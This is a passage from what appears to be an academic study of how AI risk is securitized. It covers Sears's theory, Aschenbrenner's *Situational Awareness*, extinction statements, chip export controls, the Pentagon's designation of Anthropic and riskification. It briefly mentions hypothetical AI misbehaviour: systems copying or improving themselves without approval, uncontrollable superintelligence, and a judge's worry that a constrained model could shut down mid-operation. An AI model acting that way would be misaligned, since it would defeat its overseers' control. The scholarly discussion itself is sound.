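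Sears studied three of the ten cases in depth, including atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. Many scientists and some politicians argued that the bomb had made national rivalry too dangerous to continue. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, quotes the American delegate Bernard Baruch, who in June 1946 called the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead". Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

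The Biological Weapons Convention, whose history Sears traces from 1968 to 1972, fits the theory less well. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies throughout those years, so rivalry alone does not rule out agreement. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little by agreeing to ban them. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) also questions whether the convention should count as a success, because the Soviets cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. By Sears's own definition it probably shouldn't, since a treaty that one great power secretly ignores does little to reduce the danger.

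Sears's use of great-power consensus is also somewhat circular. Consensus here means that the great powers agree that humanity is in danger and that the danger calls for exceptional action, and this agreement is already most of what successful securitization would involve. The conditions behind the consensus are more useful, because researchers can look for them before they know how a campaign ends.

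The third detailed case is AI, from 2014 onwards. At least two of Sears's conditions favoured the national version. China was gaining on the United States, which unsettled the balance of power, and the American commission had direct access to Congress, which scientists worried about extinction did not. It is harder to know what leaders privately believed. Sears finished the thesis before ChatGPT appeared, so its conclusions about AI predate the campaign that made extinction a familiar subject in politics.

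### Two warnings about advanced AI

The best-known text of that campaign is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people. Aschenbrenner was a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both texts treat advanced AI as a matter of survival, but they differ in almost every role that securitization theory describes.

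| | Extinction statement (2023) | *Situational Awareness* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | AI scientists, heads of AI companies and other public figures | One former AI researcher, now an investor |
| Referent object | Humanity, by implication | The United States and the "free world" |
| Threat | AI | China, or another adversary, obtaining superintelligence first |
| Measure | None, beyond making the problem "a global priority" | A government AI project, much tighter security at AI companies and a rapid expansion of American power supplies |

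The extinction statement's signatories agreed in a single 22-word sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signatories as a historic coalition. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Several professors at Chinese institutions, a Russian researcher and a member of the US Congress also signed.

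As a securitizing move, the statement is incomplete. It describes an existential threat, and the comparison with nuclear war suggests that unusual measures might be appropriate, but it contains no request for any. Setting a "priority" is part of ordinary politics. The center wanted to open up discussion and publicize that many experts took extinction seriously. In Vuori's terms, the signatories were trying to put an issue on the agenda rather than to justify a particular action. Leaving out any specific measure probably made the coalition possible, since people who wanted to halt the technology could sign the same sentence as people who were building it.

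Aschenbrenner, by contrast, described the measures in detail. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduces the essay's chapter summaries, in which he predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because no start-up can handle superintelligence. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) brought some of the essay's starkest predictions to a general readership, including that American companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within one to two years.

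The last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, sets out three principles of what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI Realism": superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". The second rules out a pause, on the grounds that liberty "will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Aschenbrenner concedes under the third that people may be unable to control superintelligent systems, but calls that danger manageable.

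Word counts support the view that the essay is mainly about the nation. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times, though this comparison is a little unfair because Aschenbrenner also writes "mankind", which occurs three times in the last chapter alone. "Existential" appears seven times. Three of these refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to a danger that AI poses to everyone. The scenario that Aschenbrenner reports losing the most sleep over is better evidence than either count. In it, China or another adversary steals an AI system that can do AI research, just as such systems are about to start improving very quickly.

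Aschenbrenner wants to protect the free world as well as the United States, so the essay's concern is not only national. He also seems to believe that everyone would be better off if the free world's values won. This resembles the macrosecuritization of the Cold War, in which a superpower fought for its own position in the name of a universal ideal. A bloc can therefore be the referent object of a macrosecuritization without any promise of restraint towards people outside it. The important difference for Sears's argument is whether the speaker needs an enemy, and Aschenbrenner's case depends on one.

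### Can an essay help to start a race?

Critics who draw on Sears accuse Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race that the essay describes. Aschenbrenner presents the essay as a forecast, and opens the last chapter with the physicist James Chadwick remembering when, in 1941, the atomic bomb came to seem inevitable. The critics read the essay as a performative in Austin's sense, because telling officials that their country will have to win a race to superintelligence also urges them to run it.

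Critics argue that once officials believe the nation will not survive losing, they will race even if no serious competitor exists. Their preparations alarm the other side, which then becomes a competitor. A pause or a shared international project starts to look like surrender, and people who question the race are less likely to be heard. Critics also think a country is unlikely to slow down after gaining a lead. The Manhattan Project, for example, began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany had surrendered.

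The critics also think one essay can matter, because small groups of experts have shaped securitizations before. Scientists helped persuade governments to act on the ozone hole and nuclear winter. Aschenbrenner compares the people who understand AI to the physicists Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Szilard and Oppenheimer helped create the atomic bomb and later failed to get it under control, while Teller campaigned for larger bombs.

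The timing counts against the strongest form of this charge. The American and Chinese governments were competing over AI years before Aschenbrenner wrote, so his essay could have intensified the race but not started it. Governments also have material reasons to compete that depend little on rhetoric. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons. If that is even roughly true, officials would want superintelligence however writers described it.

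The cases Sears counts as successes are consistent with this material explanation. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer when industry could develop substitutes, and the United States gave up biological weapons it did not expect to need. Perhaps the great powers protect humanity when they have to sacrifice little to do so, and talk of a common threat accompanies the decision rather than causing it. Testing this would require cases in which restraint required a large sacrifice and the appeal to humanity still prevailed. The limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which Belfield suggests adding to the list, might be one.

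Whether national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure is a historical question, on which the ten cases provide evidence but not proof. A critic therefore can't show by definition alone that national securitization is dangerous, even if failure is defined to mean that the danger remains. Macrosecuritization could also fail while the danger shrinks for another reason, such as effective regulation that nobody had to justify as an emergency measure.

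Aschenbrenner's defenders also ask whether anybody could securitize AI on behalf of humanity. Critics tend to show that this would be better than a national race without showing that it could happen between Washington and Beijing. If it couldn't, a national project should be compared with what companies and regulators would otherwise do. Critics answer that technical standards, safety tests and legal duties already exist without any emergency, and that a national race would endanger them. This is a reasonable argument for ordinary politics, but critics who make it concede that securitizing AI on behalf of humanity may not be possible.

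The two sides disagree most deeply about what a lead in AI is for. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to be far enough ahead that they have time to be careful, for example by spending an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous moment. This makes national advantage a means of protecting everyone. The plan works only if researchers can work out how to control superintelligence in about that time, and if a government that has told its citizens they are in a race for survival would then agree to stop for six months.

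### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, develops Sears's argument in a way that relies less on rhetoric. It examines how states adopt a technology that could destroy them and why they then cannot give it up. Its main case is the atomic bomb, with possible lessons for climate engineering and AI.

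Timing is part of the answer. In the 1940s, people disagreed over whether the bomb threatened humanity, so there was no agreement on exceptional measures when they would have been easiest to take. By the time most people recognized the threat, states had built armies, alliances and strategies around the weapon, and removing it had become very difficult. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Lewis-Jones adds a psychological obstacle, arguing that nuclear states have made their weapons part of their identity and so resist disarmament even where it would favour their own survival.

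The other part is incentives. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but would make one far worse if deterrence ever failed. The chance of failure in any one year may be low, so each generation can enjoy the benefit and pass most of the risk to the next. Voters don't have to reason this way deliberately. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems, partly because it seems distant and partly because they feel unable to do anything about it.

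It is less clear that AI works like this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes dangers that persist for as long as a situation lasts, such as nuclear war, from dangers that belong to a single transition. Many people who worry about superintelligence put it in the second group, because they expect the danger to pass once researchers have built a system that reliably does what people want. The comparison with the bomb holds only if researchers never quite finish that work, or if a solution can later fail. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate how the incentives might work by comparing AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so climbing one more always looks worthwhile.

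If the lock-in argument is right, changing how politicians talk would not be enough to protect humanity. A leader who sincerely regarded AI as a threat to the species could still gain from another year of development and leave the risk to a successor. The argument also gives a reason to act early, since companies and armies that come to depend on a technology will defend it. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people discuss nuclear weapons and military AI, finds that speakers describe both technologies as either apocalyptic weapons or indispensable to national survival, while efforts to regulate them have been disputed, stalled or collapsed.

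### Who speaks for humanity?

Some of Sears's critics share the concern about catastrophe but distrust the referent object. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response also titled *Existential security*, argue that anyone who sets out to protect "humanity" has to decide what humanity is and who may act for it. Colonial powers spoke of "humanity" and "civilization" while classing some peoples as savages who belonged to nature. The word "humanity" can also hide large differences between those who create a danger and those who would suffer most from it. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states and experts could pursue their own interests in humanity's name, and that a "global security elite" would do the protecting.

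Hobson and Corry also question Sears's theoretical assumption that the logic of security stays the same when the referent object changes from a state to a species. They argue that Wæver derived that logic from a particular history, in which governments after the Second World War claimed special powers to protect sovereign states. Applying it to the planet may bring the emergency powers without the institutions that limit them at home. They cite a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as protection against technologies that could let small groups cause mass destruction. They also warn that treating distant risks as immediate threats could spread emergency measures much further than anyone intended.

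The objection applies to the extinction statement because nobody elected its signatories to represent humanity, and some of them ran the companies that were building the technology. Their warning could still be true and sincere, and people who build something may know the most about its dangers. But the signatories who ran these companies also had an interest in which measures followed, since rules that only a few large companies could afford to meet might protect those companies' market position as well as humanity.

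Sears came to share some of these doubts. Belfield quotes remarks from September 2020 in which Sears asked who defines humanity and for what purpose, and admitted to "papering-over difference" to create a single humanity to protect. Sears concluded that a global priority requires a global discussion. Hobson and Corry do not offer another referent object, but their argument does not support leaving security to nations, which also have a poor record of speaking for all their citizens. Their questions are most useful once somebody proposes a measure, because nobody can see before then who would hold the new powers and whom those powers would restrict.

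### The extinction campaign from 2023 to 2026

The campaign has alternated between broad warnings and specific demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for an exceptional measure, a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The extinction statement, published two months later, called for no such measure. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about extinction risk in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

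Supporters then tried to turn the warning into law. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. Bareis and colleagues note that it was meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced models "not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Although supporters justified the bill by citing an unprecedented danger, testing and liability are familiar tools of regulation.

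Other participants addressed the great-power problem directly. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In their statement, they recalled how cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. This matches Sears's description of humanity securitization almost exactly, since speakers from both rival powers identified a common danger and called for mutual restraint. But they were scientists, and Sears's theory requires agreement between governments.

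In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Unlike the 2023 sentence, this statement is a complete securitizing move because it pairs the danger with a measure that would break with how governments normally treat a commercial technology. It also sets conditions for ending the ban, which emergency measures often lack.

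By 2026 the campaign had attracted critics who rejected the threat itself as well as the choice of referent object. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support and a tendency to describe AI systems as though they were human rivals. Few of the papers considered the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such system would depend on. The reviewers wanted regulators to look at how AI is already built into society, including the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

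The review is better evidence about academic writing than about the danger. It covers only English-language papers from two databases, and it leaves out later research because the search was run in September 2024. It also excludes blogs, books and commentaries, where it acknowledges that most of the debate takes place. Campaigners had made many of their most detailed arguments there, and Aschenbrenner had made the case for a national project.

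## Have audiences accepted these claims, and have extraordinary measures followed?

Under the Copenhagen School's stricter test, a securitization succeeds when an audience accepts that a threat is existential and endorses emergency action, and the actor then breaks free of the normal rules. American AI policy suits this test because the statutes, court records and polls are public. Useful questions for each measure are which rule officials broke, who agreed, and whether ordinary law would have achieved the same result.

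It is not always obvious what counts as breaking a rule, so it is more useful to ask whether officials removed a protection that people normally have and gave security as the reason. American law has many national security exceptions that let officials skip public consultation or exclude a supplier without a hearing. Officials who use these exceptions are obeying the law, but if that meant they had broken no rule, securitization could hardly happen in any country with emergency legislation.

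### Chip export controls

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, calls the chip export controls of October 2022 a successful securitization because they turned commercial supply chains into strategic choke points. The evidence is mostly the controls themselves. But Max also says securitization succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim of a threat. Officials can issue such controls on their own authority, so the controls don't show that they persuaded anyone else.

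Congress had agreed to these controls only in general terms, when the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the government broad powers over sensitive exports. The first controls followed four years later. Governments had already restricted trade in military and nuclear technology for decades, so the 2022 controls were unusual mainly in their scale and in applying to a product with a huge civilian market.

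The newest controls look more like emergency action. Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. It restricts exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw an unusually high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

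Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. The Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 act to skip this step, which agencies often do only in emergencies, and the rule took effect three days later. The department probably moved quickly because a long consultation would have given buyers time to stock up. But companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences, which suggests the department did not expect disaster within weeks.

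The department also had a reason to look strict at that moment, whatever it thought about the threat from China. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a scandal connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Federal investigators had been examining whether Megaspeed and other foreign firms were diverting Nvidia chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats wanted records of how officials had handled the case.

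Officials also disagreed on how serious the threat was. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relies on CNN's reporting, describes divisions within the Trump administration over selling advanced chips abroad. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A government that sells exceptions is still weighing security against money, as it would in ordinary trade policy, and is not giving the threat the absolute priority that Wæver described.

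### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Trump administration took more drastic action against an American company, Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

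According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, the department would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The department was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

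Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump accused it of endangering American lives and national security, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence.

These statements had the form of a securitizing move, since two people in high office described a threat and demanded immediate action. But the threat they described was to troops and military operations, not to the country's survival. They also objected to a private company limiting what the armed forces could do with AI, rather than presenting AI itself as the danger. Anthropic, meanwhile, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

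Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin examined the designation under a 2010 law that Congress passed to protect military systems from sabotage by an "adversary". Before using the law, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but Lin found no record that the department had considered any. The department's whole justification was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

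On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had also denied the company a chance to respond before taking away its right to compete for federal work, and had shown no urgency that could excuse this. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

Ordinary law would have been enough. Lin noted that the department could choose another supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts the designation with ordinary procurement, which would have let the department wind down the relationship.

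The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation, which was made under a 2018 supply-chain law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military AI purchases during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

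The judges disagreed partly over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, with or without hostile intent, so Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at people who use deception to subvert systems. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce terms that the department considers too restrictive becomes a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, shares this worry.

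The majority was also concerned about how Claude might behave. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Both can be true, because a model could fail as a result of its training without Anthropic interfering. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is a reason for caution about all such models, and does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

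The outcome may still change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law.

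### Did anyone believe the claim about Anthropic?

Federal agencies obeyed the presidential order within days. The personnel office blocked access to Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and the agency that manages American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Because these officials were following an order, their compliance is weak evidence that they thought Anthropic was dangerous.

The government's other conduct suggests its leaders did not think so either. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

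Many people with national security experience openly rejected the claim. Retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did 149 former judges and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, the employees acting in a personal capacity.

The judges in the majority decided that the law left the secretary to weigh the dangers of a new technology, and that Hegseth's judgment had been reasonable. This fits Vuori's view of securitization better than the sociological one, because the judges could confirm that the government held a special power without sharing the fear that led the government to use it.

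### Proposals that have not become law

Measures that need new legislation have made much less progress. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme. It mainly suggested long-term contracts for private companies and top priority for their supplies under existing defence rules, rather than the wartime secrecy and state control that the comparison implies. Congress could provide the contracts and priority through ordinary spending laws, but it appears never to have acted on the proposal.

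In 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety, a request closer to a real suspension of the rules. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that agreed to slow down together could face prosecution or lawsuits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

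In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about a formal antitrust exemption opposed it as unnecessary but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify for companies which conversations the law already allows, without changing the law. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its respondents may not represent all antitrust specialists. Still, an exceptional measure such as an exemption is hard to justify when officials have not yet tried an ordinary one such as guidance.

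*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees on Chinese models that anyone can download and adapt. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

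The chairs' proposed remedies were milder than their warning. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives. Governments routinely decide what their contractors may use, and subsidies are normal industrial policy. A ban on private use would have been exceptional, but they did not recommend one for companies in general. Their party loses control of the House in January 2027, so they will soon have less power to act on the report.

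By early December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much control they would give the government:

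| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

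The power to limit the growth of capabilities would be a striking intrusion into private research. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is slow for an emergency. Requiring approval before release resembles the rule for new medicines, which companies may not sell until a regulator has judged them safe and effective. All three proposals would have to pass both houses of Congress and be signed by the president or survive a veto. AI is highly politicized in the Copenhagen School's sense, but the proposals' supporters are asking for new rules and don't need permission to break existing ones.

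### Voters, companies and allies

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll from October 2026. Someone can think this without believing that AI threatens the survival of the country or of humanity, and without wanting emergency powers to deal with it. The poll is therefore better evidence of support for regulation than of a completed securitization.

Many Americans may also doubt that AI will soon be powerful enough to justify such measures. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the Anthropic employees who responded. Warnings about superintelligence rest on similar expectations of rapid progress, which most American adults do not appear to share.

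The midterm elections of November 2026 also gave no one a mandate for exceptional action, although they showed some popular support for candidates who favour regulation. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These are familiar political grievances about who pays and who benefits. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while those backed by the industry did poorly.

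Companies have been a difficult audience for claims that AI is a national security threat. Businesses that adopt Chinese models have chosen the cheaper product despite years of official warnings about China. They may think the warnings are exaggerated, or they may accept them and assume that the danger will fall on somebody else.

Allies have been cautious too. Max describes European policymakers resisting American pressure to cut ties with Chinese AI suppliers, arguing that this would be expensive and that ordinary commerce posed no direct threat. But Washington needs less foreign agreement when it controls the product. The new chip rule affects buyers in Singapore and Brazil whether or not their governments accept the argument behind it, because the chips come from American companies.

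### Does familiarity protect AI from security claims?

Max explains in general terms where security claims about AI are likely to succeed. He divides artificial general intelligence into "low-AGI", commercial systems used by the public, and "high-AGI", systems that states develop for defence and intelligence. He applies an idea from psychology, that people think about distant things in abstract terms and close things in concrete ones. People who work with a commercial model every day know its faults and uses, so they tend to resist claims that it threatens civilization. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival state's secret system, so officials can describe it as they like.

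In this account, securitization depends on more than familiarity. It also becomes easier as AI gets closer to offering a decisive military advantage, when governments can move its development into secret programmes, and when rivalry between states has already made people fearful.

Companies that use Chinese open-weight models have not treated them as a threat, which supports the prediction, but low prices would produce the same behaviour. The Anthropic dispute is a more interesting test, because the judges differed in how closely they examined the same company's technology. Lin considered detailed evidence about how the department tests and runs Claude, and rejected the claim. By contrast, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She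 later joined the majority that upheld the designation.

This fits Max's theory well, but the two courts were also applying different laws, and the D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to deference on national security. Henderson heard the same arguments as Rao and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". The Defense Department is even harder to reconcile with the theory. It had used Claude for two years and had no complaint about its security before the contract dispute, but its leaders still made the claim. Familiarity may make listeners harder to convince without discouraging speakers who want something.

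Other cases fit Max's account less well. Max expects security claims to succeed for state programmes directed at a distant rival. A Manhattan Project for AI would be such a programme, but the proposal stalled. Ordinary Americans have also become familiar with commercial AI without becoming comfortable with it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and at about the same time most adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

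The categories are also circular. Max treats advanced chips as a commercial product that the export controls moved into the high-AGI domain. If a successful security claim can turn low-AGI into high-AGI, finding successful claims in the high-AGI domain is unsurprising. Researchers could avoid this circularity by classifying each technology before anyone tries to securitize it. Chips would then count against the prediction, because they were commercial goods that their makers and buyers knew extremely well.

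### How far has securitization succeeded?

The table below uses Karyotis and colleagues' scale to grade the measures that succeeded.

| Measure | Normal protection removed | Would ordinary law have been enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Freedom to sell; in 2026, public consultation as well | Partly, since export licensing is itself ordinary law | Conflicted success |
| Designation of Anthropic | A chance to respond before exclusion | Yes | Precarious success |
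| Manhattan Project-style programme | None | Yes | Stalled |
| Antitrust waiver | Antitrust law, for safety talks | Probably, with guidance | Stalled |
| Limits on Chinese open-weight models | None beyond normal contract conditions | Yes | Exceptional powers never needed |
| Three frontier AI proposals | None, though they would create strong new powers | They would be ordinary law | Exceptional powers never needed |

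The chip controls come closest to a lasting success. They began under Biden and Trump has extended them, so they no longer depend on one president's view of China. They remain in the "conflicted" category because officials still argue over them and have sold exceptions. The designation of Anthropic departed further from normal practice but is less secure, since one court has struck down half of it and the full D.C. Circuit may review the rest.

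Neither measure clearly meets the first part of the Copenhagen School's test, because there is little sign that an audience accepted that anyone's survival was threatened. The claim that China threatens America's position passes the school's weaker test, which requires only that a claim resonate enough with its audience. The claim that AI threatens humanity has helped put regulation on the agenda but has not yet led to an exceptional measure by the federal government.

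This pattern seems to depend more on who has the power to act than on how familiar people are with the technology. The administration restricted chips and excluded a supplier on its own authority, while proposals that depended on Congress have stalled or are still pending. With so few cases this conclusion is tentative, but it may explain why acceptance is so hard to find in 2026. Congress had already granted the necessary powers in 2010 and 2018, mostly with foreign adversaries in mind and before anyone was using chatbots like Claude. Officials who wanted to use those powers against a chip buyer or an AI company only had to persuade judges that the old laws covered the new case, without going back to Congress.

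## Is AI governed as a risk rather than a threat?

The three proposals before Congress in December 2026 don't fit neatly on the Copenhagen School's range from ordinary politics to emergency. They would break no existing rules, but they would treat advanced AI differently from most other products. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, described this middle ground in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), a decade before ChatGPT. He argued that politicians can present an issue as a risk instead of a threat, and that this produces a different kind of politics with its own advantages and dangers.

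### Threats, risks and ordinary problems

Corry was responding to scholars who thought risk had become the new security. They saw governments acting against hypothetical dangers and making emergency measures permanent to do so. Corry agreed that security politics was changing but thought these scholars had conflated two claims.

For Corry, a threat is a direct cause of harm, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. When an arsonist burns down a wooden town, the arsonist is the threat, and the closely packed timber houses are the risk, because they let one fire destroy everything. The townspeople can hunt for the arsonist or change the building code. The hunt ends with an arrest, but the code has to stay in force for as long as people live there. Corry calls measures like the code second-order security, because they address the conditions behind the harm. Riskification is the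 process by which speakers turn an issue into a matter of second-order security.

Corry kept the Copenhagen School's view that issues become security matters through language, and argued that a danger becomes a political risk only when somebody presents it as one. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the European Union's AI policy, contrasts this with the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society". Beck thought that industrial progress inevitably creates new dangers, so risk is a condition of modern life.

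According to Lingevičius, Corry's riskification has three elements. There is still a referent object, but it is endangered partly by its own vulnerability. The speaker identifies conditions that could lead to harm, rather than an enemy. The speaker then proposes to control those conditions through a long-term programme of laws, standards and monitoring, rather than through emergency powers. The referent object becomes a "governance-object", which people try to change as well as protect.

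*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that includes riskification alongside securitization and ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for their study of American texts, and the table follows their version.

| | Securitization | Riskification | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly harm a valued object and threatens its survival | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | The issue is one that people can measure, adjust and manage |
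| Political imperative | Defend the object against an outside threat | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by weighing the issue against other goods |
| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Justifies precaution, such as safety margins | Justifies trade-offs |

The same danger can appear in all three columns. A minister who warns that a hostile state is about to shut down the country's hospitals with AI-written malware is making a securitizing move, and may ask for secret powers to strike first. If the minister says instead that hospitals run old software that many different attackers could exploit, the obvious response is to replace the software, keep backups and test new AI models for hacking ability. If the opposition replies that the money would save more lives if spent on nurses, the issue is back in ordinary politics.

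### Why climate policy suggested the distinction

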